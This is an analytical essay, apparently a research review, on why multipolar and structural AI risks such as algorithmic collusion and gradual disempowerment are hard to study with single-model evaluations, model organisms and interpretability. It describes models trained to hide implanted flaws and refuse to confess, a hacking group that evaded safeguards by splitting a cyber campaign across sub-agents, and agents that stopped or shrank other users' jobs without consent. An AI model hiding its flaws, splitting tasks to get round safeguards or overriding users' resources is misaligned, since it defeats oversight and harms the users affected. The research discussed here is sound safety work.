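# Why multipolar and structural AI risks are hard to study with AI safety's usual empirical methods

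## What these risks are and what an experiment on them would need

Multipolar and structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) come from interactions among many AI systems, companies, states and people. Most AI safety research instead addresses dangers in which one model has a flaw or one person misuses a model. A multipolar risk arises when several AI systems or their owners interact and none of them controls the outcome. A structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single faulty system or malicious user to blame. The two overlap, and much recent writing concerns a scenario that involves both, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

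AI safety researchers learn about models mainly through single-model methods, which study one AI model at a time. These include evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do), model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the risks of interacting AI systems "systematically underappreciated and understudied". It says this is partly because such systems have been rare so far and partly because even a single agent poses many unsolved problems. Another possible reason is that the field's usual methods are poorly suited to studying these risks.

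### A multipolar case and a structural one

The German petrol market is a small, real multipolar case. In 2017, software that sets prices automatically became widely available to filling stations there. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station priced. Because stations that chose to adopt may have differed from the rest to begin with, the economists used adoption decisions at company headquarters as an outside source of variation. Stations with no local rival gained nothing from the software. Where two or three stations shared a market, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted it, so no owner could have produced the increase alone, and nobody needed to tell the software to collude. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 version of the study,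 give the increase as 28% in two-station markets.

The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. By that definition, as Bales (2025) observes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, human civilisation has always been multipolar, even when the United States was at its most dominant after the Cold War. The risk lies in what can go wrong in a multipolar world once AI systems take many of the actions in it.

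The term "structural" comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Those categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's carelessness or a criminal's access. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked what had made that step likely. Their clearest example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state keeping enough weapons safe to strike back after an attack. If AI lets a rival track submarines and missile sites that used to be hidden, then in a crisis even a purely defensive state has a reason to strike first. The resulting war might be fought without AI, and no system would have malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They compare it to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, though historians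 still argue over how much that mattered.

Their essay also offers a rough test, which is that a risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. Similarly, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off.

Incentives can also shape the AI systems themselves. In Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jerky ride would compare badly with competitors' cars. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author argue that the crash can be both an accident and a structural failure, because "structural" describes a way of looking at a risk rather than a separate class of risk. On their view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk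 is structural. One can still ask how much of a given risk comes from incentives, and the term is most useful when nearly all of it does.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) rests on a similar idea. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. The serious example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another ever faster, until they no longer need people as workers or customers and use up what people need to live. Critch tells three versions of this story, all with the same ending. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers do in another. In the third, banks automate themselves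 instead of being bypassed by the companies.

The outcome of Critch's story may depend on the individual systems being misaligned, since an AI that really served its company's owners would presumably not let them starve. If so, single-model research is the right remedy. Hammond and colleagues hold that aligning AIs to different actors does not prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge. That is surely right for conflict in general, since lawyers who serve their clients faithfully still fight lawsuits, but it does not show that the conflict must end as badly as it does in Critch's story.

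### Three ways for groups of AI systems to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, such as wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of lakes. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as among the petrol stations.

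Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the related argument that common standards and protocols can help agents that miscoordinate, because those agents are missing their own objectives, but agents that collude or fight may be doing exactly what their incentives reward.

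The report also lists seven conditions that make the failures likelier:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows what another does not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where competition or training favours bad behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to each other in feedback loops;
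- trouble with commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security, meaning new openings for attack.

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation said in *New Report* that most of these dynamics had not yet appeared.

An experiment in Hammond and colleagues' report illustrates emergence, the appearance in a group of a property that its members lack on their own. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on the Indian rule (pull over to the left). Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment is small and the models are old, but the logic does not depend on the experiment's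 size or the models' age. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states more generally that some hazards are entirely absent when agents operate alone.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the slow-loss scenario. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

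The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people as well as they do because people steer them. People do this openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because institutions can't run without human labour and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and payment for labour about 60%, and people can spend because firms need their work and pay them for it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a vicious ideology has been limited in the harm it could do, because it needed living people to sustain it.

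Kulveit and colleagues then suppose that AI removes the need for human participation. Firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, as is often true now of governments that depend on oil revenue. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems pursue those rewards more effectively.

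Fixing the problem in one part of society tends to weaken another part. For example, if the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs despite apparent plenty. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe. This loss can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, which is why *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as both unintentional and multi-agent.

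The argument depends mostly on the claim about unintended steering, which is also the hardest part to check. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the importance of this steering is hard to see because nobody has ever observed its absence. Oil states come closest to lacking it, but they still employ human police.

Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice, organise and fight back. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion against such efforts. But the forecast depends on how strong the resistance would be relative to the pressure, which neither side has measured.

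### What an experiment supplies

Suppose researchers want to know whether a change in training makes a model lie more. They can test this fairly directly because they have five things.

1. A unit they can copy. A model is software, and its developers can duplicate it at will.
2. Something they can change, such as the training data, while they hold the rest fixed.
3. A comparison without the change: the same model, trained the old way.
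4. An outcome they can measure, here the number of false answers to a fixed set of questions.
5. A result within useful time, which means days or weeks.

An economy offers much less, partly because there is only one to study. Individual countries are poor substitutes for copies because they differ in many ways. They also trade and compete, so one country's choice changes the outcome in the others. For example, Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic gains from AI to protect human influence, the strongest economies may end up being the ones where people have the least say.

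Statisticians call this interference. Treating one person or firm changes the outcomes of others, so there is no untouched comparison group. In the petrol station case, a trial might give pricing software to one station in each two-station town and use its rival as the comparison. But the rival can see the new prices and adjust its own. The trial would probably also miss the rise in margins, which Assad and colleagues found only where every station had adopted the software. Researchers could instead assign the software to whole towns, if the towns do not compete with each other. That would not work for the whole economy, because there is no separate economy to compare it with.

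General-equilibrium effects are a related problem. They work through prices, wages or competition, so they reach everyone, treated or not. One company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages and loses few sales as a result. If all companies do this, households lose the income they used to buy the companies' goods. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model in which wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete. A study of early adopters, or of the early years, could accurately report a gain and still miss the losses that come with wider or later automation.

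An economy's taxes and laws can be changed, but researchers rarely control them, and governments change them for reasons related to the outcome being studied. If a state restricts AI in hiring because unemployment is already rising, the unemployment rate afterward is a poor test of whether the restriction works.

Institutions also respond to being studied and governed. Jedlička uses the standard example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Forecasts about AI could have a similar effect. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, people who expect machines to take over a kind of work stop training for it, and that brings the takeover closer. A warning might also set off a political movement that prevents the predicted outcome. In either case the forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens, unlike a published prediction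 about bacteria in a petri dish.

These harms could also take decades to appear. Kulveit and colleagues credit public education and the rule of law with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, after two generations. If AI undid such a link as slowly, researchers who waited for the result would be describing AI systems that were long obsolete, and their findings would come too late for anyone to act on.

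The outcome itself may be the hardest part to study, because people disagree about what counts as losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as compatible with a large and prosperous population, so judging whether it has happened requires a normative choice about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies "situational disempowerment" in individuals' use of AI assistants and treats societal disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive.

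*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment as what a person could have attained with no AI adviser minus what they can now expect to attain, with both amounts valued by the goals they held at the start. For humanity as a whole, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the collective capacity to set and reset goals. The two definitions differ when people change their minds, because the first keeps applying the old goals while the second treats the ability to change goals as what needs protecting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even within military AI, the concept still needs a formal framework defining it.

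### Stand-ins, and how to check them

Researchers can't copy an economy, so they build smaller systems that they can copy. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals follow written rules, and the researcher observes the overall outcome of their interactions. In a generative simulation, language models generate the individuals' behavior. Researchers can also directly study language-model agents, which are language models that have memory, tools and a goal and act over many steps. A sandbox economy is a system in which AI agents transact with one another. It is defined by whether somebody designed it and how separate it is from the human economy.

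Researchers who use a stand-in have to check whether its results also hold in the real world. Validation means comparing a model's output with facts that nobody used to build it. A simulated petrol market tuned to German prices proves little by reproducing those prices. If it also shows margins rising only when every station adopts the software, and nobody built that pattern in, it has passed a real test. Hammond and colleagues call for research on how well simulations match real deployments.

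A result is robust if it still holds after changes to the set-up that should not matter. If the simulated stations collude when they are named A and B but compete when they are named North and South, the result depends on the names and is not robust.

External validity is whether a result from one setting holds in the setting one cares about. The petrol study could be entirely right about German filling stations and still be a poor guide to AI agents that negotiate rents or wages in ordinary language.

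## What single-model methods measure and what they miss

Evaluations, model organisms and interpretability studies all take advantage of how easily researchers can copy a model and keep it fixed. They differ mainly in what researchers change between runs.

### How the three methods work

An evaluation gives a finished model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. One of the best-known measures of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

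As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the work starts with people. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. A simple version is

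p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, whatever b is. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should finish about a third of four-hour tasks.

METR keeps the tasks and scoring fixed, varies the model, and measures the success rate. This lets researchers compare models on self-contained tasks that a program can score. However, a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do every eight-hour job. METR gives several reasons, including that most jobs involve dealing with other people.

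METR finds that horizons have grown exponentially, and this trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in the human times and finds that the horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal ratios also don't mean equal progress. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

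Researchers know a model organism's flaw because they put it there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used model organisms to compare ways of finding hidden flaws. The researchers gave each copy of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the copy not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

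Every run used the same investigator, but the flaw, the training and the investigator's tools varied. A run succeeded if one of the investigator's ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, and fell to 22.3% with a tool that altered the target's internal workings to make it more honest.

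Since the researchers know the right answers, these differences are good evidence about the tools, at least for flaws implanted in these ways. The best tool did very well on models trained with documents and much less well on those trained with conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a similar finding that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. Studying implanted flaws also can't establish how often the same flaws arise by accident.

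Interpretability studies keep the model fixed and look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers often use linear probes, simple formulas trained to predict some fact about the input from the activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes probes that tell hazardous cases from benign ones inside a Qwen model. Given one case of each kind, a probe would rank the hazardous one higher about 98% of the time. The model's own answers identified hazards less reliably, a gap the paper puts at 53 percentage points. The researchers then tried four ways of changing the model's internal processing so that its answers would reflect the information the probes had detected, but even the best corrected only a minority of the errors.

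A successful probe shows that the information is present, and a successful intervention shows that some internal feature affects the answer, but neither fully explains how the model reaches its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that one push on the activations may alter several features. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a push made three models less willing to accept results from a faulty tool, but at its strongest setting it also made them less accurate when the tool was right.

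Behavioural tests of a single model share a form that *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) sets out. The researcher chooses a distribution of prompts, D, and an indicator, M, which is 1 if an answer is bad and 0 otherwise, then estimates how often M is 1 on prompts drawn from D. Both choices cause problems for studying multipolar risks. In a group, much of what an agent reads comes from other agents, so D changes when their behaviour does. And M scores one answer at a time, so it misses harm that comes from a combination of individually acceptable answers.

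### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Suppose four shops sell the same goods and each lets an AI agent set its price. A shop pays $600 a day for rent and staff, plus $4 for each item it sells. When all prices are equal, each shop sells 100 items a day, so the full cost of an item is $10. If one shop undercuts another, ten customers a day move to the cheaper shop for each dollar of difference. Each agent can change its price by $1 at a time. Each shop starts at $12 and makes a profit of $200 a day.

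One agent considers cutting its price to $11. It would take ten customers from each of its three rivals and sell 130 items, raising its owner's profit to 130 × $7 − $600 = $310. Customers would pay less, and the rivals would still earn $120 each. Nobody testing this agent would object to the cut. But the other three agents have the same reason to cut, and once all four charge $11, each has a reason to cut to $10.

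| Price at all four shops | Daily profit of each shop | Profit of one shop that cuts by another $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | $200 | $310 |
| $11 | $100 | $180 |
| $10 | $0 | $50 |
| $9 | −$100 | −$80 |
| $8 | −$200 | −$210 |

The price settles at $8, which is $2 below the full cost. Each price cut left that shop's owner better off than not cutting, given the other prices at the time, and no agent ever sold an item for less than the $4 the item itself cost. But together the owners have gone from earning $800 a day to losing $800 a day. Customers save $1,600 a day, at least until shops start to close.

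*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates this effect in real language models. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent chose where to send a request. Every agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition, all nine members of a group saw the same number, and in the other each saw a different one. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same 216 prompts.

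The individual choices were also nearly the same, so an evaluator who looked at the answers one at a time would have found almost no difference between the conditions. The model Sol sent 160 requests to option A when group members shared a number and 158 when they did not. Yet none of its 24 groups completed all eight jobs in the first condition, while nine did in the second. With Gemini, one group did so in the first condition and 13 in the second. Presumably agents that saw the same number tended to make the same choice and got in each other's way.

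People can exploit this gap. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a hacking group that got around a model's safeguards by dividing a cyber campaign among several sub-agents.

### One agent compared with a team

The most direct way to measure what single-model tests miss is to give the same job to one agent and to a group of copies. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) showed that teams could get more done while behaving worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then examined why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

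In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up. The job was done either by a single agent or by a team of nine, in which a manager split the work into eight modules, one for each of eight coders.

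With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not consistently make worse teams across tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's score, or even from the team's behaviour on the other task.

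Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents in a group each leave a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than the single agent. Pooled across models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. Statistically adjusting for the three behaviours reduced it to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

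The 84% is not a causal estimate and does not prove the mechanism, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviours. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every judgement. On the recommender task, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, a share that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview's teams had the smallest gap on that task even though they never detected the misinformation.

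The attempts to close the gap are better evidence, because the researchers did assign those at random. Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, a group chat recovered 54 of the gap's roughly 60 points for Mythos Preview but none for Opus 4.6. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the pooled sepsis score by 26 points. A safety document that the manager wrote raised it by 15. The two together raised it by 32, which put teams slightly above the single agent. On the recommender task, the combination recovered about 8 of the gap's 12 points.

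No agent in these teams had to be faulty. A coder that sticks to its assigned module is following instructions, which developers generally want, but this also leaves nobody in charge of the complete program.

### One agent for each user

The members of those teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people and draw on the same limited resource. It compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. The 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers competing to get fixes into a software release, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends arranging a joint order or booking. The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings.

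| Setting | Score | Opus 5: team / coordinator | Sonnet 5: team / coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Software release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best feasible | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |

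In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. The joint orders failed partly because of the software that connected the agents. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it in time in only 47–67% of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the check.

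More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams without messaging did about 11 points better than teams with it, perhaps because they could still share information through patient notes and the calendar.

The coordinator is a demanding comparison because it sees every user's request at once. Its lead combines the benefits of full information and a single decision-maker. Rival companies or strangers would also be unlikely to let one agent act for all of them. The results show how much a group loses by dividing the work, but not how much of that loss anyone could recover in practice.

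### From an agent's traits to a group's outcome

Single-model tests can still help identify problems in groups, because groups consist of individual models. If a thousand agents are copies of one model with a secret loyalty, an audit of one copy might find it. Single-model tests can also measure habits that matter mainly when agents work together, such as whether an agent checks work outside its own task.

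The clinic results support this reply, because changing how each agent behaved was enough to prevent most of the group's failures. When Sonnet 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, they often offered a waiting list or self-care advice instead. The strongest set of instructions told every agent not to offer these substitutes, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. It raised the team's success from 65% to 92%, well above the coordinator's 74%.

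But we can't always tell from a trait whether it helps or harms the group. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Most evaluators would count this as a fault, and for the users affected it probably was. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

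In the four-shop example, the outcome also depends on the number of shops and their expenses, which even a perfect test of one agent could not reveal. Suppose the agents still cut the price by $1 whenever that raises the owner's profit. If there are only two shops, each with 100 customers, a cut from $12 to $11 lowers the owner's profit from $200 to $170, so neither agent makes it. With three shops, the price stops at $10 and everyone breaks even. With four, it reaches $8. If rent and staff then cost $300 a day instead of $600, the four agents still cut the price to $8, but each shop earns $100 a day.

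To predict outcomes from agents' traits, a researcher also needs to know how many agents there are, how each responds to the others' actions, what information they receive and when, and what costs and limits they face. A test with scripted partners can partly show how an agent responds to others. The other factors are part of the agents' surroundings and may change as the agents act.

Researchers can run the whole group instead of predicting its behaviour from its parts, but this is expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that a single pass through 74 of their scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They say most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments.

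## Whether method explains the neglect

Researchers cannot rerun an economy, and even small teams of AI agents can be expensive to study. This suggests a simple explanation for the neglect of multipolar and structural risks. On this explanation, researchers study what their tools can test, so a risk gets less work than its importance warrants if it has no testbed, meaning a set-up in which researchers can produce the problem on demand and measure it.

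This explanation is right only if multipolar and structural risks get little research, they deserve more, and the lack of testbeds is the reason they don't get it. Counts of published papers are some evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

### How much work there is

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (2023), by Weidinger and Isaac of Google DeepMind, describes an early review that sorted safety evaluations by how much of a system's surroundings they covered. Of the evaluations, 85.6% examined capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong. A human interaction test might measure whether users believe the errors, and a systemic impact study might measure whether public trust falls.

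Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They assigned each paper to the topic that fitted it best, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety.

The largest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), is more recent. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. This yielded 2,182 safety papers, of which 93.8% relied on automated metrics (scores that a program computes). About 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system.

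Silva and Oduro also report that 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, close to the 97.5% for all papers in the sample. The figure therefore does not show that safety researchers, more than others in the sample, address only computer scientists. The sample included no economics, finance or political science journals, so it could not have shown safety work there.

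The table compares topics that appear in both counts, although their definitions differ slightly.

| Topic | Conference papers (of 2,182) | Company papers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 19 |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 9 |
| Model organisms | 3 | 1 |
| Control (preventing harm from models that may be misaligned) | 2 | 0 |

Multi-agent safety is rare in both columns, but so are some topics that need only one model. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities have plenty of testbeds and make up 11% of the company papers, but only 0.5% of the conference papers. Researchers probably publish much of this work as preprints and company reports, which Silva and Oduro did not count. The same may be true of multi-agent work.

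*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of how AI safety and AI ethics research overlap, found only six papers connecting the two fields on its rarest theme, that safe individual systems do not guarantee a safe group. By contrast, about 14–16% of papers discussed how racing to build AI makes safety a collective-action problem. Racing is a structural risk that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory, so the lack of a testbed does not by itself keep a topic out of the literature.

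### What the counts leave out

These counts depend heavily on what researchers include as safety research. Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, leaving out systemic risks. Delaney and colleagues also left out research on making the surroundings of AI systems safer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a broader definition, covered five companies and six universities over a period about twice as long, and collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers, compared with 80 for Delaney and colleagues.

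Searches also miss relevant work. Delaney and colleagues say their count of zero understates what companies do, because they searched for certain words in titles and required a company researcher as first author. For example, they missed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents that DeepMind first published in 2021. Arthur Conmy commented on Stein-Perlman's link post *IAPS* (2024) that their data also missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work in the period.

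The most serious omission is work in other disciplines. Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations is among the best evidence of a multipolar harm, but economists wrote it, and none of these counts would have included it.

Even a perfect count would measure only how much attention a risk gets. Judging how much it should get requires a separate measure of importance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the following five years. The experts rated risks within their expertise, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds.

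On a severity scale from 1 to 5, competitive dynamics (racing among developers or states) scored 3.49, the same as dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation scored 3.47. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6% for competitive dynamics, 18.0% for power centralisation and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

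These experts evidently take structural risks seriously. However, Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics partly as pushing developers to release unsafe systems, so some of the expected harm would come from individual faulty models. A five-year horizon also leaves out much of the harm gradual disempowerment might do. Severity ratings don't determine how many papers a risk deserves, because a severe risk may deserve little research if research can't do much about it.

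### Beliefs and incentives

Researchers may neglect gradual harms because they expect societies to notice and correct them. Jedlička comes close to this view when he objects that gradual scenarios leave out people who fight back, though he is criticizing the scenarios, not discussing research priorities. If this expectation were the main reason for the neglect, researchers should be giving plenty of study to fast failures among many AI systems, which leave people little time to correct them. Delaney and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which interactions among trading algorithms helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Yet research on multi-agent safety is rare in both counts, so this expectation could at most explain the neglect of slow harms.

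Others consider a takeover by misaligned AI more urgent. Silva and Oduro quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of humans as "the apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They also quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once humanity is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Both were answering questions about present-day harms such as surveillance and bias, so neither was comparing misaligned single systems with multipolar risks. Hammond and colleagues argue that solving alignment first would not be enough, because capable agents with nearly identical goals can still produce disastrous results together.

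Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for 28 papers at the ten conferences, or 1.3% of the safety total. A field that put misaligned systems first should publish much more than that about them. Beliefs about urgency may guide particular organisations, but they do not explain what these conferences publish.

Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), puts structural risks out of scope, partly because each often needs its own approach. This concern about tractability is separate from the lack of testbeds, because researchers might be able to reproduce a harm without having a general remedy for it. If tractability is the obstacle, better testbeds alone will not lead to much more research on structural risks.

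Saeri and colleagues' panel was fairly hopeful about racing. It estimated that practical, cost-effective safeguards would lower the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, to 7%. The estimate for power centralisation fell less, to 11%, and one expert doubted that technical interventions alone could reverse centralisation. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a higher starting estimate has more room to fall. The safeguards could also be anything organisations and governments might do, so an engineer could share the panel's optimism and still see no useful experiment to run.

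Companies may have commercial reasons to neglect these risks. Delaney and colleagues point out that people can blame the developer when one system fails, but it may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems cause a failure together. Each company then has less of its reputation at stake, and governments find it harder to write rules. Testing competitors' systems together could also raise antitrust concerns. But companies do have a commercial interest in agents that cooperate well.

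If these incentives explain the neglect, companies should do less multi-agent safety work than other researchers. The company count included no multi-agent papers, but this is only weak evidence that they do less. At the conference rate of 19 papers in 2,182, a random set of 80 papers would contain no multi-agent paper about half the time.

### Safety as engineering

The neglect might also come from how researchers define their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reject the increasingly popular idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on private concentrations of power. They argue that the field's boundaries matter because these influence what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. Someone who thinks of AI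 safety as engineering can regard an arms race as a grave danger and still leave studying it to political scientists.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the focus on models by drawing on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. Its central idea is that safety is a property of a whole system, including the operators, work rules and surroundings, so nobody can establish that an AI model is safe by examining the model alone.

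Engineers who study a single model can assess only its reliability, which is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system can be accurate and still be used to persecute a minority. Aviation weather models make mistakes, but flights can remain safe because real-time measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe therefore wants engineers to set safety goals for the whole system and derive from them what each component must do.

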